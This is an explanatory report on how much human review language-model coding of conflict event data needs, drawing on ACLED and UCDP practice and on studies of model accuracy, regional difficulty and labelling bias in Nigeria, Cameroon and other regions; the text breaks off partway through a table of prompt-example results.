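# Human Oversight of AI Conflict Monitoring: How Much Review, and Where

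## How conflict events are recorded and where people check them

Conflict event data are records of single incidents of political violence or protest. Each record gives a date, a place, the actors, the type of incident and the number of reported deaths. Researchers build the records from news stories, human rights reports and messages from local contacts. They turn written accounts into rows of data by following fixed rules in a codebook, a process called coding.

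Three producers of conflict data come up constantly. Armed Conflict Location and Event Data (ACLED), a US non-profit, covers the whole world and publishes every week. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), at Uppsala University in Sweden, began recording armed conflicts in the 1980s and focuses on lethal violence. The Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone (GDELT) uses software to code events. ACLED and UCDP have always relied on people, but language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to process and generate it, can now do several parts of the job quickly and cheaply. Every producer therefore has to choose which parts to automate and how much of the output people should still check.

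### From a report to a record

In an invented case, a local radio station reports that gunmen killed "dozens" of people "last week" in a village near a market town. Two days later, a national newspaper, quoting the army, reports that soldiers fought militants in the same district.

ACLED's researchers collect reports by working through fixed lists of sources each week, and a sourcing platform keeps the lists consistent, according to ACLED's (2023) note on its coding and review. If a village's radio station is not on the list, or has closed, the village drops out of the data. Reviewers will not notice, because they look at records and no record exists. ACLED can go back and add a source later, but it does so sparingly because the work takes so much time. In *Assessing Challenges*, a talk he gave as ACLED's head of global data collection, Hart (2025) said that local and traditional sources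 had become scarcer or less reliable in some regions. He blamed funding cuts, crackdowns on independent reporting and the shift to social media.

The next step is to filter reports for relevance. ACLED includes uses of force that have a political purpose or political effects, with no minimum number of deaths. The gunmen in the village might be rebels or robbers, and a filter strict enough to keep out ordinary crime will also drop some real attacks whose motive the reporter did not know. Software can also mistake a story about a cancelled march for one about a march that took place, because the two share most of their words.

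The coder must then decide whether the radio station and the newspaper describe one incident or two. Under ACLED's codebook, different kinds of violence between the same actors in the same place on the same day usually count as one event. An incident with different actors counts as a separate event, and fighting that lasts five days counts as five. The total will be too high if the coder misses a duplicate and too low if they merge separate incidents. ACLED also keeps standard lists of actors and places, because a group with two names could otherwise get two records for the same attack.

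Coders have to estimate some of the details they enter. If a report says "last week", the coder enters the middle of that week and a code that marks the date as imprecise. If it describes a village as "near" a town, the coder can enter the town's coordinates, also with a code for lower precision. The coder records unidentified attackers as an "Unidentified Armed Group", "dozens" of dead as 12, and "hundreds" as 100. If reports give different death tolls, the coder uses the lowest until a better figure appears, and if no report mentions deaths, the coder enters 0. The deaths column alone doesn't show whether a 12 is an actual count or an estimate from the word "dozens".

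ACLED warns that death tolls are typically the most biased and least accurate part of conflict reporting. The problem extends beyond ACLED. In *The underreported death toll of wars*, Vesco, Randahl and colleagues (2026) surveyed UCDP's coders to reassess the reported figures. A program can add cruder errors, such as recording the city where the reporter filed the story as the location of the attack.

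### Battles and violence against civilians

The coder also has to give the event a type. ACLED has six.

| Event type | What ACLED records under it |
|---|---|
| Battles | Violence between two organised armed groups |
| Explosions/Remote violence | One side's use of bombs, shells, drones, mines and similar weapons |
| Violence against civilians | An organised armed group's violence against unarmed people who are not fighting |
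| Riots | Violence or destruction by crowds or mobs of three or more |
| Protests | Public gatherings of three or more people who do not use violence |
| Strategic developments | Other politically important events, such as peace talks, major arrests and looting |

In the invented case, the radio station's account points to violence against civilians. If the newspaper is describing the same incident and the army is right about it, the event is a battle, and much more changes than one word. When civilians die in the course of a battle, ACLED adds their deaths to the battle's total and mentions them in a note. It creates no separate event for them, does not list them as actors, and leaves blank the column that marks attacks on civilians. An analyst who filters the data for such attacks will never see the village. (Had the militants fought the soldiers and then separately attacked the villagers,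 ACLED would record two events.)

The laws of war allow the parties to an armed conflict to kill enemy fighters, within limits, but forbid them to attack civilians on purpose. An event recorded as a battle may well have been lawful, while one recorded as an attack on civilians would normally be a crime. However, ACLED's categories are not legal findings, and they sometimes differ from the law. ACLED may record an off-duty soldier as a civilian if attackers kill him at home, because he was unarmed and could not fight back, but under the laws of war he generally remains a lawful target. Troops can also commit crimes during an event that ACLED correctly records as a battle. ACLED's own definitions of an attack on civilians differ too. The codebook's criterion is whether the victims were unarmed non-combatants, while a shorter list of event types from ACLED (2023) adds that the armed group must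 have acted "deliberately", which is harder to establish from a news story.

Governments and armed groups have reasons to dispute how an event is labelled. ACLED reproduces a press account of an airstrike in Nigeria that officials said had hit a terrorist enclave. Residents and rights groups said it hit a popular market and killed many civilians. ACLED's rules classify an airstrike outside a ground battle as Explosions/Remote violence whoever the victims are, so the dispute here would be about the entry in the civilian targeting column.

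UCDP similarly distinguishes battle-related deaths from "one-sided violence", its term for attacks on civilians by a government or an organised group. In the Uppsala University press release *UCDP*, Gunnarsson (2026) put deaths from one-sided violence in 2025 at around 76,500, more than five times the 2024 figure and the highest since 1994. That total depends on thousands of decisions about which category a death belongs in.

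Governments and aid agencies use these records to make decisions. The Dutch foreign ministry uses ACLED's data to monitor conflict worldwide, and Italy's asylum agency uses it to check conditions in migrants' countries of origin when assessing claims. The Danish Refugee Council feeds the data into a model so that it can act before people have to flee, and Mercy Corps uses it to design aid programmes. Aid agencies also use event maps to judge which roads and districts their staff can reach. Hart added accountability as a use, and a record of who attacked whom, where and on what day is a useful starting point for an investigator.

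Early warning depends on the event type as well. According to The Economist's *AI models are being used to predict conflict*, published in May 2026, ACLED feeds its data into CAST, a model that UN agencies use to forecast political violence up to six months ahead. For the Brazilian state of Ceará in July 2023, CAST correctly predicted two battles, four attacks on civilians and no bombings. Because CAST forecasts battles and attacks on civilians separately, a coder who confuses the two in the historical data can also introduce errors into the forecast.

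### Review, publication and revision

An ACLED researcher's draft records go through three rounds of human review before publication. First, the researcher rereads the week's events for consistency and flags difficult decisions, such as the appearance of a new armed group. A research manager then checks the records against the source material and compares them with others from the region. The global methodology team does the final review, comparing coding across regions (ACLED 2023, updated February 2025). ACLED uploads the data after automated cleaning and formatting checks.

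This arrangement is well suited to catching inconsistency. A manager who sees that two researchers treat vigilantes differently can correct one of them. But if every available source repeats the army's account of the village, all three reviewers will see that same account, and the record will probably pass review.

ACLED publishes more than 375,000 events a year and has a team of over 150 researchers, each covering a country or a set of countries. Spread evenly, that is about 2,500 events a year for each researcher, or nearly 50 a week, on top of reading the sources. Hart spoke of over 3,000 sources in more than 80 languages. The figures are over 5,000 sources and over 100 languages in ACLED's statement of its standards, and 75 languages in its codebook. The lists have probably grown, though ACLED may also count differently from page to page.

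Hart acknowledged that this puts pressure on the organisation, because expert coding costs money and takes time, and rivals with AI-driven datasets are faster. ACLED has responded with automated tagging and targeted scraping, in which programs copy new material from chosen sources. It has also adjusted its quality checks to prioritise timely publication. The published summary of Hart's talk does not specify which checks changed, so the three rounds may no longer run exactly as ACLED described them in 2023 and early 2025.

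ACLED revises published records when new information appears. A group may claim the village attack a month later, or a human rights organisation may publish a list of the dead, and ACLED then changes the record under the same identification number. Two analysts who download the same dataset, one in March and one in September, can therefore get different totals without either having made a mistake.

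ACLED uses a language model to add tags, which are extra labels, to events. Its guide to its Ukraine data (ACLED, 2025) describes four tags for attacks on energy, health, education and residential buildings. ACLED's staff trained the model further on their own examples, and each week it reads the notes column and assigns the tags. Researchers have already summarized each event in the notes, so the task is much easier than working from raw news. ACLED publishes the new tags before checking them, and its staff review them over the following week. By February 2025, ACLED had used the new tags to track the more than 5,500 events on which it based its report *Bombing into submission* (2025).

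At that date researchers still assigned every other tag by hand. Then, on 20 July 2026, an automated label replaced the reported wording for crowd size at protests and riots (ACLED, 2026). The label has five values, from "very small" (fewer than 20 people) to "massive" (10,000 or more).

In late 2026, ACLED uses software mainly to gather material before coding and to add labels afterward. Researchers still decide whether an event is a battle or an attack on civilians. ACLED also writes in its statement of standards that its data "can't be replicated by AI", which is more a sales claim than a finding.

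UCDP has moved more cautiously, at least in public. Its coders read over 50,000 news reports a year, according to *Automation of the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP)* (Eck, 2018). Eck's project aimed to build tools that would make those coders more efficient, and explicitly not to automate the coding completely. In 2026 UCDP issued version 26.1 of its main event dataset, which it updates once a year. Between annual editions it releases provisional "candidate" events, which it extracts from its systems on the 20th of every month, according to the *UCDP Candidate Events Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh, 2026).

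Others have built models on UCDP's work. Hugging Face's *flan-t5-large · UCDP Conflict Event Extraction* is a fairly small language model that anyone can download. It takes a news article and its date and fills in 14 fields, including actors, place and casualties. Its developers kept only documents about single events that lasted one day, which excludes the messier reports that take coders the longest. The model's existence doesn't show that UCDP's own coders use such a tool.

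GDELT uses software to extract events directly from the news, and comparisons with researcher-coded data have found large differences. A newer service, GDELT Cloud, groups GDELT's articles into stories and automatically generates conflict events modeled on ACLED's codebook, using its event types and its rules for actors and places. In 2026 it was still in beta, and its operators said that accuracy and coverage would improve. They do not use ACLED's data, and ACLED forbids anyone to train AI systems on its data to create a substitute. As a result, a record reviewed by several people and one produced by a program can carry the same label, "battle".

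### Five degrees of oversight

The arrangements above, and others that a monitoring organisation might adopt, differ in how much of the output a person sees.

1. A person codes, with suggestions from a machine. The software may find reports, group those that seem to concern one incident, or propose an actor's name, but the person writes the record. Eck's project had this in view.
2. A person approves every record. The model fills in all the fields, and nothing goes out until somebody has accepted or changed it. The reviewer now starts from a finished answer, and may accept it too readily.
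3. A person sees only flagged records. The flag might be a new armed group, a high death toll, a keyword or a low confidence score, which is the probability that a model attaches to its own answer. Everything else goes out as the model left it.
4. A person audits a sample. Somebody checks, say, 200 records out of 10,000 and estimates from them how often the model errs. The mistakes among the other 9,800 stay in the data.
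5. Nobody checks. The software's output is the published record, as with GDELT.

An organisation can use several of these kinds of review at once. Most of an ACLED record is checked more closely than anything on the list, since one person codes it and others review it. The Ukraine tags get the flagged kind of review, in which staff look at events that the model tagged and events whose notes contain a relevant keyword. This review happens after publication, so anyone who downloads the data on the first day gets the model's unreviewed output.

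### Counting the errors

To choose among these arrangements, an organisation needs to know how often a model is wrong and what kinds of mistakes it makes. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, local experts have already labelled 1,000 events as battles or attacks on civilians, and a model sorts the same events into those two categories.

| | Model: attack on civilians | Model: battle |
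|---|---|---|
| Experts: attack on civilians (200) | 150 | 50 |
| Experts: battle (800) | 40 | 760 |

If the analyst is looking for attacks on civilians, the 40 battles the model labelled as attacks are false positives, and the 50 attacks it labelled as battles are false negatives. Accuracy is the share of all events the model labelled correctly, 910 out of 1,000, or 91%. Precision is the share of events labelled as attacks that really were attacks, 150 out of 190, or 79%. Recall is the share of real attacks the model found, 150 out of 200, or 75%.

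Accuracy alone can be badly misleading. A program that labelled every event a battle would be 80% accurate here but would find no attacks on civilians. Totals can also mislead. The model in the table mislabelled 90 events, yet its total of 190 attacks is close to the experts' 200.

ACLED's models for tagging Ukraine events were between 96.2% and 100% accurate on test data, depending on the sector. ACLED had balanced that data between relevant and irrelevant events, which is good practice in a test, but events in a normal week are not balanced this way. The energy model scored 96.8%. Suppose it erred equally often on both kinds of event, and only 5% of 10,000 events concerned energy sites. It would correctly tag 484 of the 500 relevant events and wrongly tag 304 of the other 9,500, so nearly four in ten of its tags would be false.

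ACLED measured accuracy again after six months of weekly use and found it was between 95.6% and 98.7%. This time it counted only events that had received a tag or matched a keyword, which are the same events its staff review. If the model failed to tag an event whose note described a damaged power station, and the note matched no keyword, the miss would not lower the score and no reviewer would look at the event.

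## Why models do worse in some regions

A model's overall error rate can hide large differences between regions. Regional difficulty is how often a given model errs on events from a given region, measured against labels from people who know the region. An organisation planning its reviews needs to know both this figure and its cause. If the model fails on the region's language, the remedy is a reviewer who reads that language, but if it fails on one kind of event, the region may have little to do with the errors.

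The most direct evidence comes from *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026), which tested six language models on ACLED events from Nigeria and neighbouring Cameroon. All six were more accurate on Nigeria, by margins ranging from less than one percentage point to nearly ten. Differences in the kinds of events in each sample probably explain a good part of the gap.

### The test in Nigeria and Cameroon

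Muki and Owolabi drew 1,000 events per country from 2020 to 2024, split equally between state actors (such as soldiers and police) and non-state actors (such as rebels and militias). For each event, the models read the note written by ACLED's researchers and chose one of ACLED's six event types. Muki and Owolabi treated ACLED's label as the correct answer.

Four of the models were open-weight, which means anyone can download their parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Muki and Owolabi used these models without further training on conflict data. They chose small ones because they are cheap and quick to run: Llama 3.2 has 3 billion parameters, Gemma 3 has 4 billion, and Mistral and OLMo 2 have 7 billion each. The other two models were domain-adapted, meaning that Muki and Owolabi trained existing models further, in this case on 81,104 ACLED events from Africa. AfroConfliBERT started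 from ConfliBERT, an earlier model for texts about political conflict, and AfroConfliLLAMA started from Llama.

| Model | Accuracy, Cameroon | Accuracy, Nigeria | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.8% | 65.4% | 3.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 66.2% | 76.0% | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68.8% | 78.5% | 9.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.9% | 79.3% | 9.4 |
| AfroConfliBERT | 94.3% | 97.2% | 2.9 |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | 96.4% | 97.0% | 0.6 |

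Two scores in the range of the open-weight models, each from 1,000 events, can differ by about four points by chance. Gemma's gap is therefore weak evidence of a regional difference, and AfroConfliLLAMA's is even weaker. The other three open-weight models clearly did worse on the Cameroonian sample.

The size of the regional gap is less certain. In the same paper's separate analysis of confidence scores, OLMo 2's accuracy is 57.5% in Cameroon and 81.0% in Nigeria, a gap of 23.5 points, compared with 9.8 in the main results. Llama's gap grows to 20 points. Every full-sample accuracy in that analysis is a multiple of half a point, which suggests a smaller test of around 200 events per country. An organisation could therefore take two very different estimates of regional difficulty for the same model from this one study.

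The domain-adapted models' high scores also call for some caution. The paper does not state whether the test events were among the 81,104 used for training. Even if they were not, ACLED wrote both sets of notes under the same conventions, so a model could have learned ACLED's house style along with the subject. Muki and Owolabi traced which part of the text most influenced AfroConfliBERT's answer for each of 20 events. It was a verb such as "killed" or "ambushed" in 60% of them and a punctuation mark in the other 40%.

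### The mix of events and the coding rules

A model's accuracy in a region depends on which types of events happen there as well as on how well it reads each type. Suppose a model gets 90% of battles and 30% of strategic developments right in every region. Where battles make up 90% of events and strategic developments 10%, it will be 84% accurate. Where the split is 70 to 30, it will be 72% accurate. The second region looks harder, although the model's accuracy on each type of event is the same in both regions.

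Something like this seems to have happened in Cameroon. Besides accuracy, Muki and Owolabi report macro recall, which averages a model's recall across the six event types so that rare types count as much as common ones. Mistral's macro recall was 75.2% in Cameroon and 66.8% in Nigeria, although its accuracy was higher in Nigeria. Gemma and OLMo 2 also had higher macro recall in Cameroon, by about eight and nine points. Llama still did better in Nigeria, but by 2.4 points, compared with 9.7 for accuracy. One weakness of macro recall is that a type with only a few examples can move the average a lot. But if three of the four open-weight models recognised the average event type better in Cameroon, their lower accuracy there can't simply mean that the country's events are harder to classify.

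In Cameroon, the models often labelled strategic developments as violence against civilians. All four open-weight models gave that label to an event in Waza where militants looted two houses, and they labelled an event in Kumba where soldiers defused a bomb as an explosion. ACLED recorded both events as strategic developments, and both domain-adapted models labelled them correctly.

These are sensible answers from a reader who has never seen ACLED's codebook, and the models had not been shown it. Muki and Owolabi's prompt named the six event types without defining them, so the models could not have learned from it that ACLED classes looting as a strategic development, along with peace talks and arrests. The open-weight models made the same mistake in Nigeria. When fighters from the jihadist group ISWAP looted drugs from a health centre in Borno, none of these models chose strategic developments.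 The difficulty here comes from looting, so a country with more looting will seem harder to classify.

In Nigeria, the models mislabelled battles and riots as several different event types. In one case, two rival confraternities, the Buccaneers and the Eiye, clashed in Abeokuta, and one person died. ACLED recorded a battle, while the six models split evenly between battle, riot and violence against civilians. A coder has to know that ACLED treats these confraternities as organised armed groups, because the word "clashed" fits a riot as well as a battle.

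For protests, OLMo 2's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.724 in Nigeria and 0.194 in Cameroon. Muki and Owolabi suggest that models may be sensitive to local context or dialect when samples are small. A simpler explanation is possible, because their list of disputed events includes three kidnappings by Cameroonian separatists that OLMo 2 labelled as protests. If the sample held few real protests, errors like these would soon outnumber the correct answers.

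Mistaking a battle for an attack on civilians, or the reverse, has the most serious consequences of any confusion, but it accounts for little of the gap. Only 22 of Mistral's 301 errors on the Cameroonian sample were of this kind. If an organisation sent reviewers to Cameroon's events because of the overall accuracy figure, they would spend much of their time on other kinds of mistakes.

Better instructions would probably remove some of those mistakes. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model received a news text and two named actors, and had to choose which of 15 categories of action the first had directed at the second. The rules are fine-grained. For example, a hunger strike counts as a threat when it is announced, a protest when it takes place and yielding when it ends. Given only the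 category names, the models averaged a macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged equally over categories) of 0.457. Short definitions raised it to 0.574, and worked examples with rules for difficult cases raised it to 0.633. An earlier system designed for this task, which uses a decision tree, still did far better, at 0.824.

He and colleagues then reversed the order of the entries in the fullest codebook without changing any definitions. On a subset of 312 texts, 21.2% of the answers changed. Accuracy hardly moved, from 61.9% to 62.5%, because the new errors roughly replaced the old ones. A measurement of difficulty therefore applies to one model with one prompt, and the records a model gets wrong can change even when its accuracy doesn't. The main results are not broken down by region, so it is unclear whether a full codebook would narrow the gap between Cameroon and Nigeria. It should help wherever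 the model makes errors because it has never seen the relevant rule, as with looting.

### Events that are hard for anyone

Some notes contain too little information to determine the event type. When unidentified gunmen attack a village, a coder has to judge whether they count as an organised armed group and whether they meant to harm civilians. A region with many such attacks would be difficult for human coders as well as models.

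The available evidence doesn't show that unidentified attackers made Cameroon harder for the models. Muki and Owolabi list 20 events per country on which their models disagreed. Going by ACLED's actor names, unidentified attackers carried out four of the Nigerian events and one of the Cameroonian ones. The paper doesn't report how many unidentified attackers are in the full samples, so the lists can't show how much this matters in either country.

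The lists contain some cases where the correct label is hard to derive from the text. In one, security forces killed two separatists in Kumbo. ACLED recorded violence against civilians, and Mistral was the only model to answer "battle". Mistral's answer looks as good as ACLED's based on the published description, but that description is abridged, and the full note may include the detail that the two were unarmed.

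To separate unclear events from clear ones that a model misreads, Muki and Owolabi devised an event ambiguity score, which runs from 0 to 1 and has four weighted parts:

- Label entropy (35%) measures how widely the models' answers spread over the event types. It is zero when all the models agree.
- Confidence uncertainty (25%) is high when no model is sure of its answer.
- Confidence dispersion (20%) is high when some models are much surer than others.
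- Text ambiguity (20%) reflects wording typical of the border between battles and violence against civilians.

An event has low ambiguity if it scores below 0.3, medium from 0.3 up to 0.6, and high at 0.6 or above. Muki and Owolabi used only low-ambiguity events to test whether small changes in wording altered a model's answer. They reasoned that if an answer flips on a clear event, the fault lies with the model.

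If all the models confidently give the same answer, the first three parts of the score are close to zero. The weights then let the wording of the event's note add at most 0.2, so the event counts as low in ambiguity however unclear the note is. An error that all the models share will therefore look like agreement on an easy case.

The score can also go wrong in the other direction. Models may disagree about an event that a coder in Bamenda would find obvious, because they have rarely encountered the place names or the armed groups. Since 80% of the score comes from the models' own behaviour, their disagreement raises it whether the event is ambiguous or the models lack knowledge. Muki and Owolabi argue for the weights but do not check the scores against how often human coders disagree.

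Note length had almost no relation to error, although the Cameroonian notes were shorter on the whole and short notes might leave out what a model needs. For every open-weight model in both countries, the correlation was below 0.06 in size, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. As a rough check, applying Llama's Nigerian error rates for short, medium, long and very long notes to Cameroon's mix of lengths raises its error rate by about 0.7 points, while the actual gap between the countries is 9.7 points. This calculation assumes the same length cut-offs in both countries.

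### Language and unfamiliar names

Every model in the Nigeria and Cameroon test read ACLED's English notes, even though much of Cameroon's press publishes in French. The language of the original reports could therefore have affected the results only through what the researchers chose to write in those notes.

In *LEMONADE*, Semnani, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models on the news articles themselves. The team, which included ACLED staff, assembled 39,786 events from 2024 and January 2025, each with a source article in one of 20 languages. The models chose among 25 detailed event types, so their scores are not comparable with scores for ACLED's six broad types. The table gives F1 scores, which in this test amount to the percentage of articles the model classified correctly. The last column gives the score of a program that always picks the most common type in that language.

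| Language | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 8B | Always the commonest type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.2 | 65.0 | 55.0 | 31.0 |
| French | 73.0 | 64.4 | 51.8 | 29.8 |
| Arabic | 73.8 | 65.2 | 54.0 | 15.8 |
| Burmese | 71.4 | 51.6 | 37.8 | 19.0 |
| Somali | 80.4 | 58.1 | 24.0 | 49.4 |
| Italian | 89.0 | 85.4 | 85.2 | 91.6 |
| Korean | 85.6 | 71.8 | 51.2 | 98.8 |

The last column shows how much the mix of events affects scores. Nearly all the Korean articles are about peaceful protests, so a program that gave every article that label would beat GPT-4o by 13 points. GPT-4o's 89.0 in Italian is also lower than the score from always choosing the most common label. Its 73.8 in Arabic is much more impressive, because the events in the Arabic articles vary so much.

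Comparing the models within one language removes this problem, since all three read the same articles. Llama scored 17 points below GPT-4o in English, 34 points below in Burmese and 56 points below in Somali. The mix of events cannot explain that pattern, so the language itself must matter a great deal for the smaller model. Across all 20 languages, the gap between a model's best and worst languages was 61.2 points for Llama, 40.2 for GPT-4o mini and 18.7 for GPT-4o. An organisation that measured regional difficulty with Llama would send its Somali readers far more work than one that used GPT-4o.

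A model that reliably identifies an event's type can still be unreliable on other details, such as the place or the number of deaths. GPT-4o extracted these details less well in some languages, scoring 85.2 in English but 72.1 in Somali, 70.9 in Burmese and 64.4 in Hebrew.

Further training improved scores on average, but not in every language. Across all languages, the best model that Semnani and colleagues trained on their data scored 87.5 for event type, compared with 79.6 for GPT-4o without such training. In Burmese, Somali and Hebrew, GPT-4o still beat all the trained models. When the team trained one model on English articles alone, its score on the complete task stayed almost the same in English but fell from 78.4 to 64.0 across all languages. A domain-adapted model can widen regional differences if its training data cover some languages better than others.

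Models also do worse with unfamiliar names. Semnani and colleagues asked models to match the people and groups in an article to a list of 10,707 actors. The best model they trained scored 84.5 on actors that appeared in its training data and 12.6 on those that did not. No system scored above 30.4 on the unseen actors. Regions where armed groups split, merge and rename themselves will keep producing new actors, so a model that tested well there last year may do worse now.

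GPT-4o, the strongest model in any of these coding tests, was released in 2024 and is several generations behind the models available in late 2026. Differences between languages were smaller for GPT-4o than for Llama, which suggests that they will be smaller still for newer models. There is less reason to expect improvement on events whose type depends on an unstated coding rule or on facts that the report leaves out.

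### Sparse reporting

The web text that models are trained on covers some wars far more than others. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) measured this imbalance for 22 countries from January 2020 to February 2026 by dividing each country's average monthly number of English-language news articles in GDELT by its average monthly number of events in ACLED. Myanmar had 0.29 articles per event and Israel had 63.9, a 224-fold gap before rounding. The seven active conflict zones with the least coverage included Myanmar, Yemen, South Sudan and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Nigeria was in the middle group, with between 2 and 10 articles per event. Cameroon was not among the 22 countries, so these figures don't show whether coverage explains the gap in accuracy between Cameroon and Nigeria.

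Nemkova then asked two models, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, to forecast whether deaths in a country would rise more than 30% above their recent level over a 30-day period. Of the 660 cases, 132 were real escalations. For the seven countries with the least coverage, Llama predicted an escalation in all 210 cases and was right in 53. For the four with the most coverage, GPT-4o predicted no escalations in 120 cases and missed the five that occurred.

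Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into categories when they should be forecasting. This is less surprising given that, in this first test, the models received only the country's name and the dates. Unless a model could recall news from that month, it had little basis for giving different answers for the same country on different dates.

A second test gave the models the number of ACLED events in each of three earlier months. Their answers changed, so they were not ignoring the counts, but their F1 scores mostly fell. In the countries with the least coverage, Llama's score fell from 0.403 to 0.342 and GPT-4o's from 0.323 to 0.167. F1 does not count correct "no" answers, and both models now answered "no" far more often. Llama's precision and recall imply that it got about 129 of the 210 cases in those countries right, up from 53, but caught only 21 of the 53 escalations. Both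 models' F1 scores rose only in the countries with the most coverage. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, scored 0.402 overall using eleven measures of recent violence and no country names. With the event counts, Llama scored 0.252 and GPT-4o 0.168. This comparison favours logistic regression, because its inputs included recent deaths and the outcome was defined by deaths.

Results also varied widely between countries with similar coverage, and grouping countries by coverage hides this variation. With the event counts, GPT-4o's F1 score rose from 0.182 to 0.750 for Myanmar but fell from 0.333 to zero for the Democratic Republic of Congo. Each score comes from only 30 cases, so none is precise.

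Sparse coverage of a country probably does less harm to coding than to forecasting, provided the model reads the language well. A forecasting model has to supply its own knowledge of the country, while a coding model works from a report that contains the facts. Myanmar had the fewest English articles per event, yet GPT-4o classified Burmese-language articles almost as well as English ones, though the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did not.

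Sparse reporting can also make the text a model receives less informative. If the only account of an attack is one short news item, no model can recover what the reporter left out. None of these studies measures how often this happens.

### Measuring difficulty before deployment

The figures for Nigeria and Cameroon are a poor basis for decisions about other places or other models. They cover two countries and six models, most of them small. The inputs were ACLED's own notes, which are probably easier to classify than raw news because the researchers have already decided which account to follow. A researcher who has concluded that an event was a battle may well write that soldiers "clashed with" militants, which reveals the correct label. The articles in *LEMONADE* were closer to real inputs, but ACLED had already recorded an event from each one.

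A country is also too large a unit to average over. The disputed Cameroonian events come from at least two conflicts, one with jihadist groups in the far north and one with separatists in the English-speaking west. These conflicts differ in their actors, kinds of violence and languages of local reporting. Averaging over both could make one look harder than it is and the other easier.

An organisation can get a better estimate by testing the exact model, prompt and codebook it plans to use on reports in their original language. As in *LEMONADE*, the test reports should be more recent than any examples used to train or instruct the model, so that they include new groups and new kinds of attack. People with local knowledge should label the reports without seeing the model's answers, and two people should independently label part of the sample. How often they disagree is a measure of ambiguity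 that, unlike the event ambiguity score, doesn't depend on the model.

The organisation should then break the results down by region, event type and language, and compare each result with the score a program would get by always giving the most common answer. It can also recalculate each region's accuracy as if all regions had the same mix of events. In the invented example of battles and strategic developments, the two regions would then have the same accuracy, and reviewers would know to look for strategic developments in both. Rerunning the test with the codebook in a different order would show how many individual answers depend on the prompt.

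The number of labelled events limits how finely accuracy can be broken down. If a model gets 80 of 100 events right, its true accuracy could easily be eight points higher or lower. With 400 events, the margin is about four points. Five regions, six event types and three languages make 90 combinations, and 100 events for each would require 9,000 labelled reports, more than most organisations could produce before starting. They could begin with the combinations where a mistake would do the most harm and group the others, as long as they treat accuracy as unknown for combinations with hardly any labels. A new model, a rewritten prompt or a new armed group is a reason to measure again.

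## Errors that lean one way

A model that confuses battles with attacks on civilians may make both mistakes about equally often, in which case many of them cancel out in the totals. Or it may make one mistake far more often than the other, which skews the totals in one direction. Demarest and Langer (2019), in *How Events Enter (or Not) Data Sets*, call the first problem unreliability and the second bias. Collecting more events makes a total less sensitive to unreliability but does not reduce bias, which is a systematic error.

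Muki and Owolabi checked whether the models' errors on events in Nigeria and Cameroon leaned toward one of the two event types, and whether they leaned toward state forces or non-state actors. The evidence for a lean between event types is strong for two of the six models. The paper's headline figure for the lean between actors mostly reflects ACLED's own labels.

### Battles recorded as attacks, and attacks as battles

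False legitimation means recording an attack on civilians as a battle. False illegitimation means recording a battle as an attack on civilians. The names refer to the legal difference between the two kinds of event. Each error has a rate:

- False legitimation rate = attacks on civilians labelled as battles ÷ all attacks on civilians
- False illegitimation rate = battles labelled as attacks on civilians ÷ all battles

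Muki and Owolabi subtract the first rate from the second. A positive result means the model leans towards recording attacks on civilians, and a negative result means it leans towards recording battles.

By ACLED's labels, the Cameroonian sample contained 339 battles and 362 attacks on civilians. Gemma labelled 62 of the battles as attacks on civilians, a false illegitimation rate of 18.3%. It labelled none of the attacks as battles, so its false legitimation rate was zero and the difference between the two rates was 18.3 percentage points. With a sample of this size, the true rate of false legitimation could be as high as about 1%, but the errors would still be very lopsided.

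| Model | Cameroon: battles as attacks (of 339) | Cameroon: attacks as battles (of 362) | Nigeria: battles as attacks (of 409) | Nigeria: attacks as battles (of 273) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 62 | 0 | 46 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 16 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 14 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| AfroConfliBERT | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Only Gemma and Llama clearly show this bias in both countries, although the paper's abstract attributes it to open-weight models in general. Mistral shows it in Cameroon but not in Nigeria. OLMo 2's lean in Cameroon falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it has almost no lean in Nigeria. The domain-adapted models made between two and four of these errors per country, too few to show a lean either way.

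Gemma may overuse one label. On the 20 Nigerian events the paper lists as disputed between models, it answered "violence against civilians" 19 times, while ACLED gave that label to four. Gemma's 19 included a curfew in Plateau State and the arrest of a militia leader. The list is not a fair sample, but a model that uses one label this often will rarely miss a real attack on civilians and will mislabel many battles. The prompt also listed violence against civilians first among the six types. When He and colleagues reordered a codebook, a fifth of the answers changed, so the order is worth testing here too.

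Muki and Owolabi interpret a positive difference as suspicion of "the actor". However, the formula does not distinguish between actors, and Gemma mislabeled attacks by both sides. It recorded an attack on civilians when a militia raided a security base and killed 12 security personnel, and again when troops ambushed a militia in Giwa.

The opposite mistake was rarer. Mistral labelled six Cameroonian attacks as battles, four of which appear in the published list of disputed events. In three of those four, the attackers were soldiers or security forces. They killed a man they mistook for a separatist in Besali, three former separatists in Balikumbat and two separatists in Kumbo. Governments have an obvious interest in describing such killings as combat.

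### Adding examples to the prompt

Muki and Owolabi repeated the Cameroonian test with three and then five solved examples of each event type in the prompt. In each cell below, the first number is battles labelled as attacks and the second is attacks labelled as battles.

| Model | No examples | Three per type | Five per type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 62 / 0 | 22 / 9 | 34 / 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35 / 0 | 19 / 15 | 12 / 13 |
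| Mistral 7B | 16 / 6 | 32 / 1 | 36 / 1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 14 / 6 | 11 / 6 | 38 / 3 |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | 1 / 3 | 3 / 7 | 4 / 6 |

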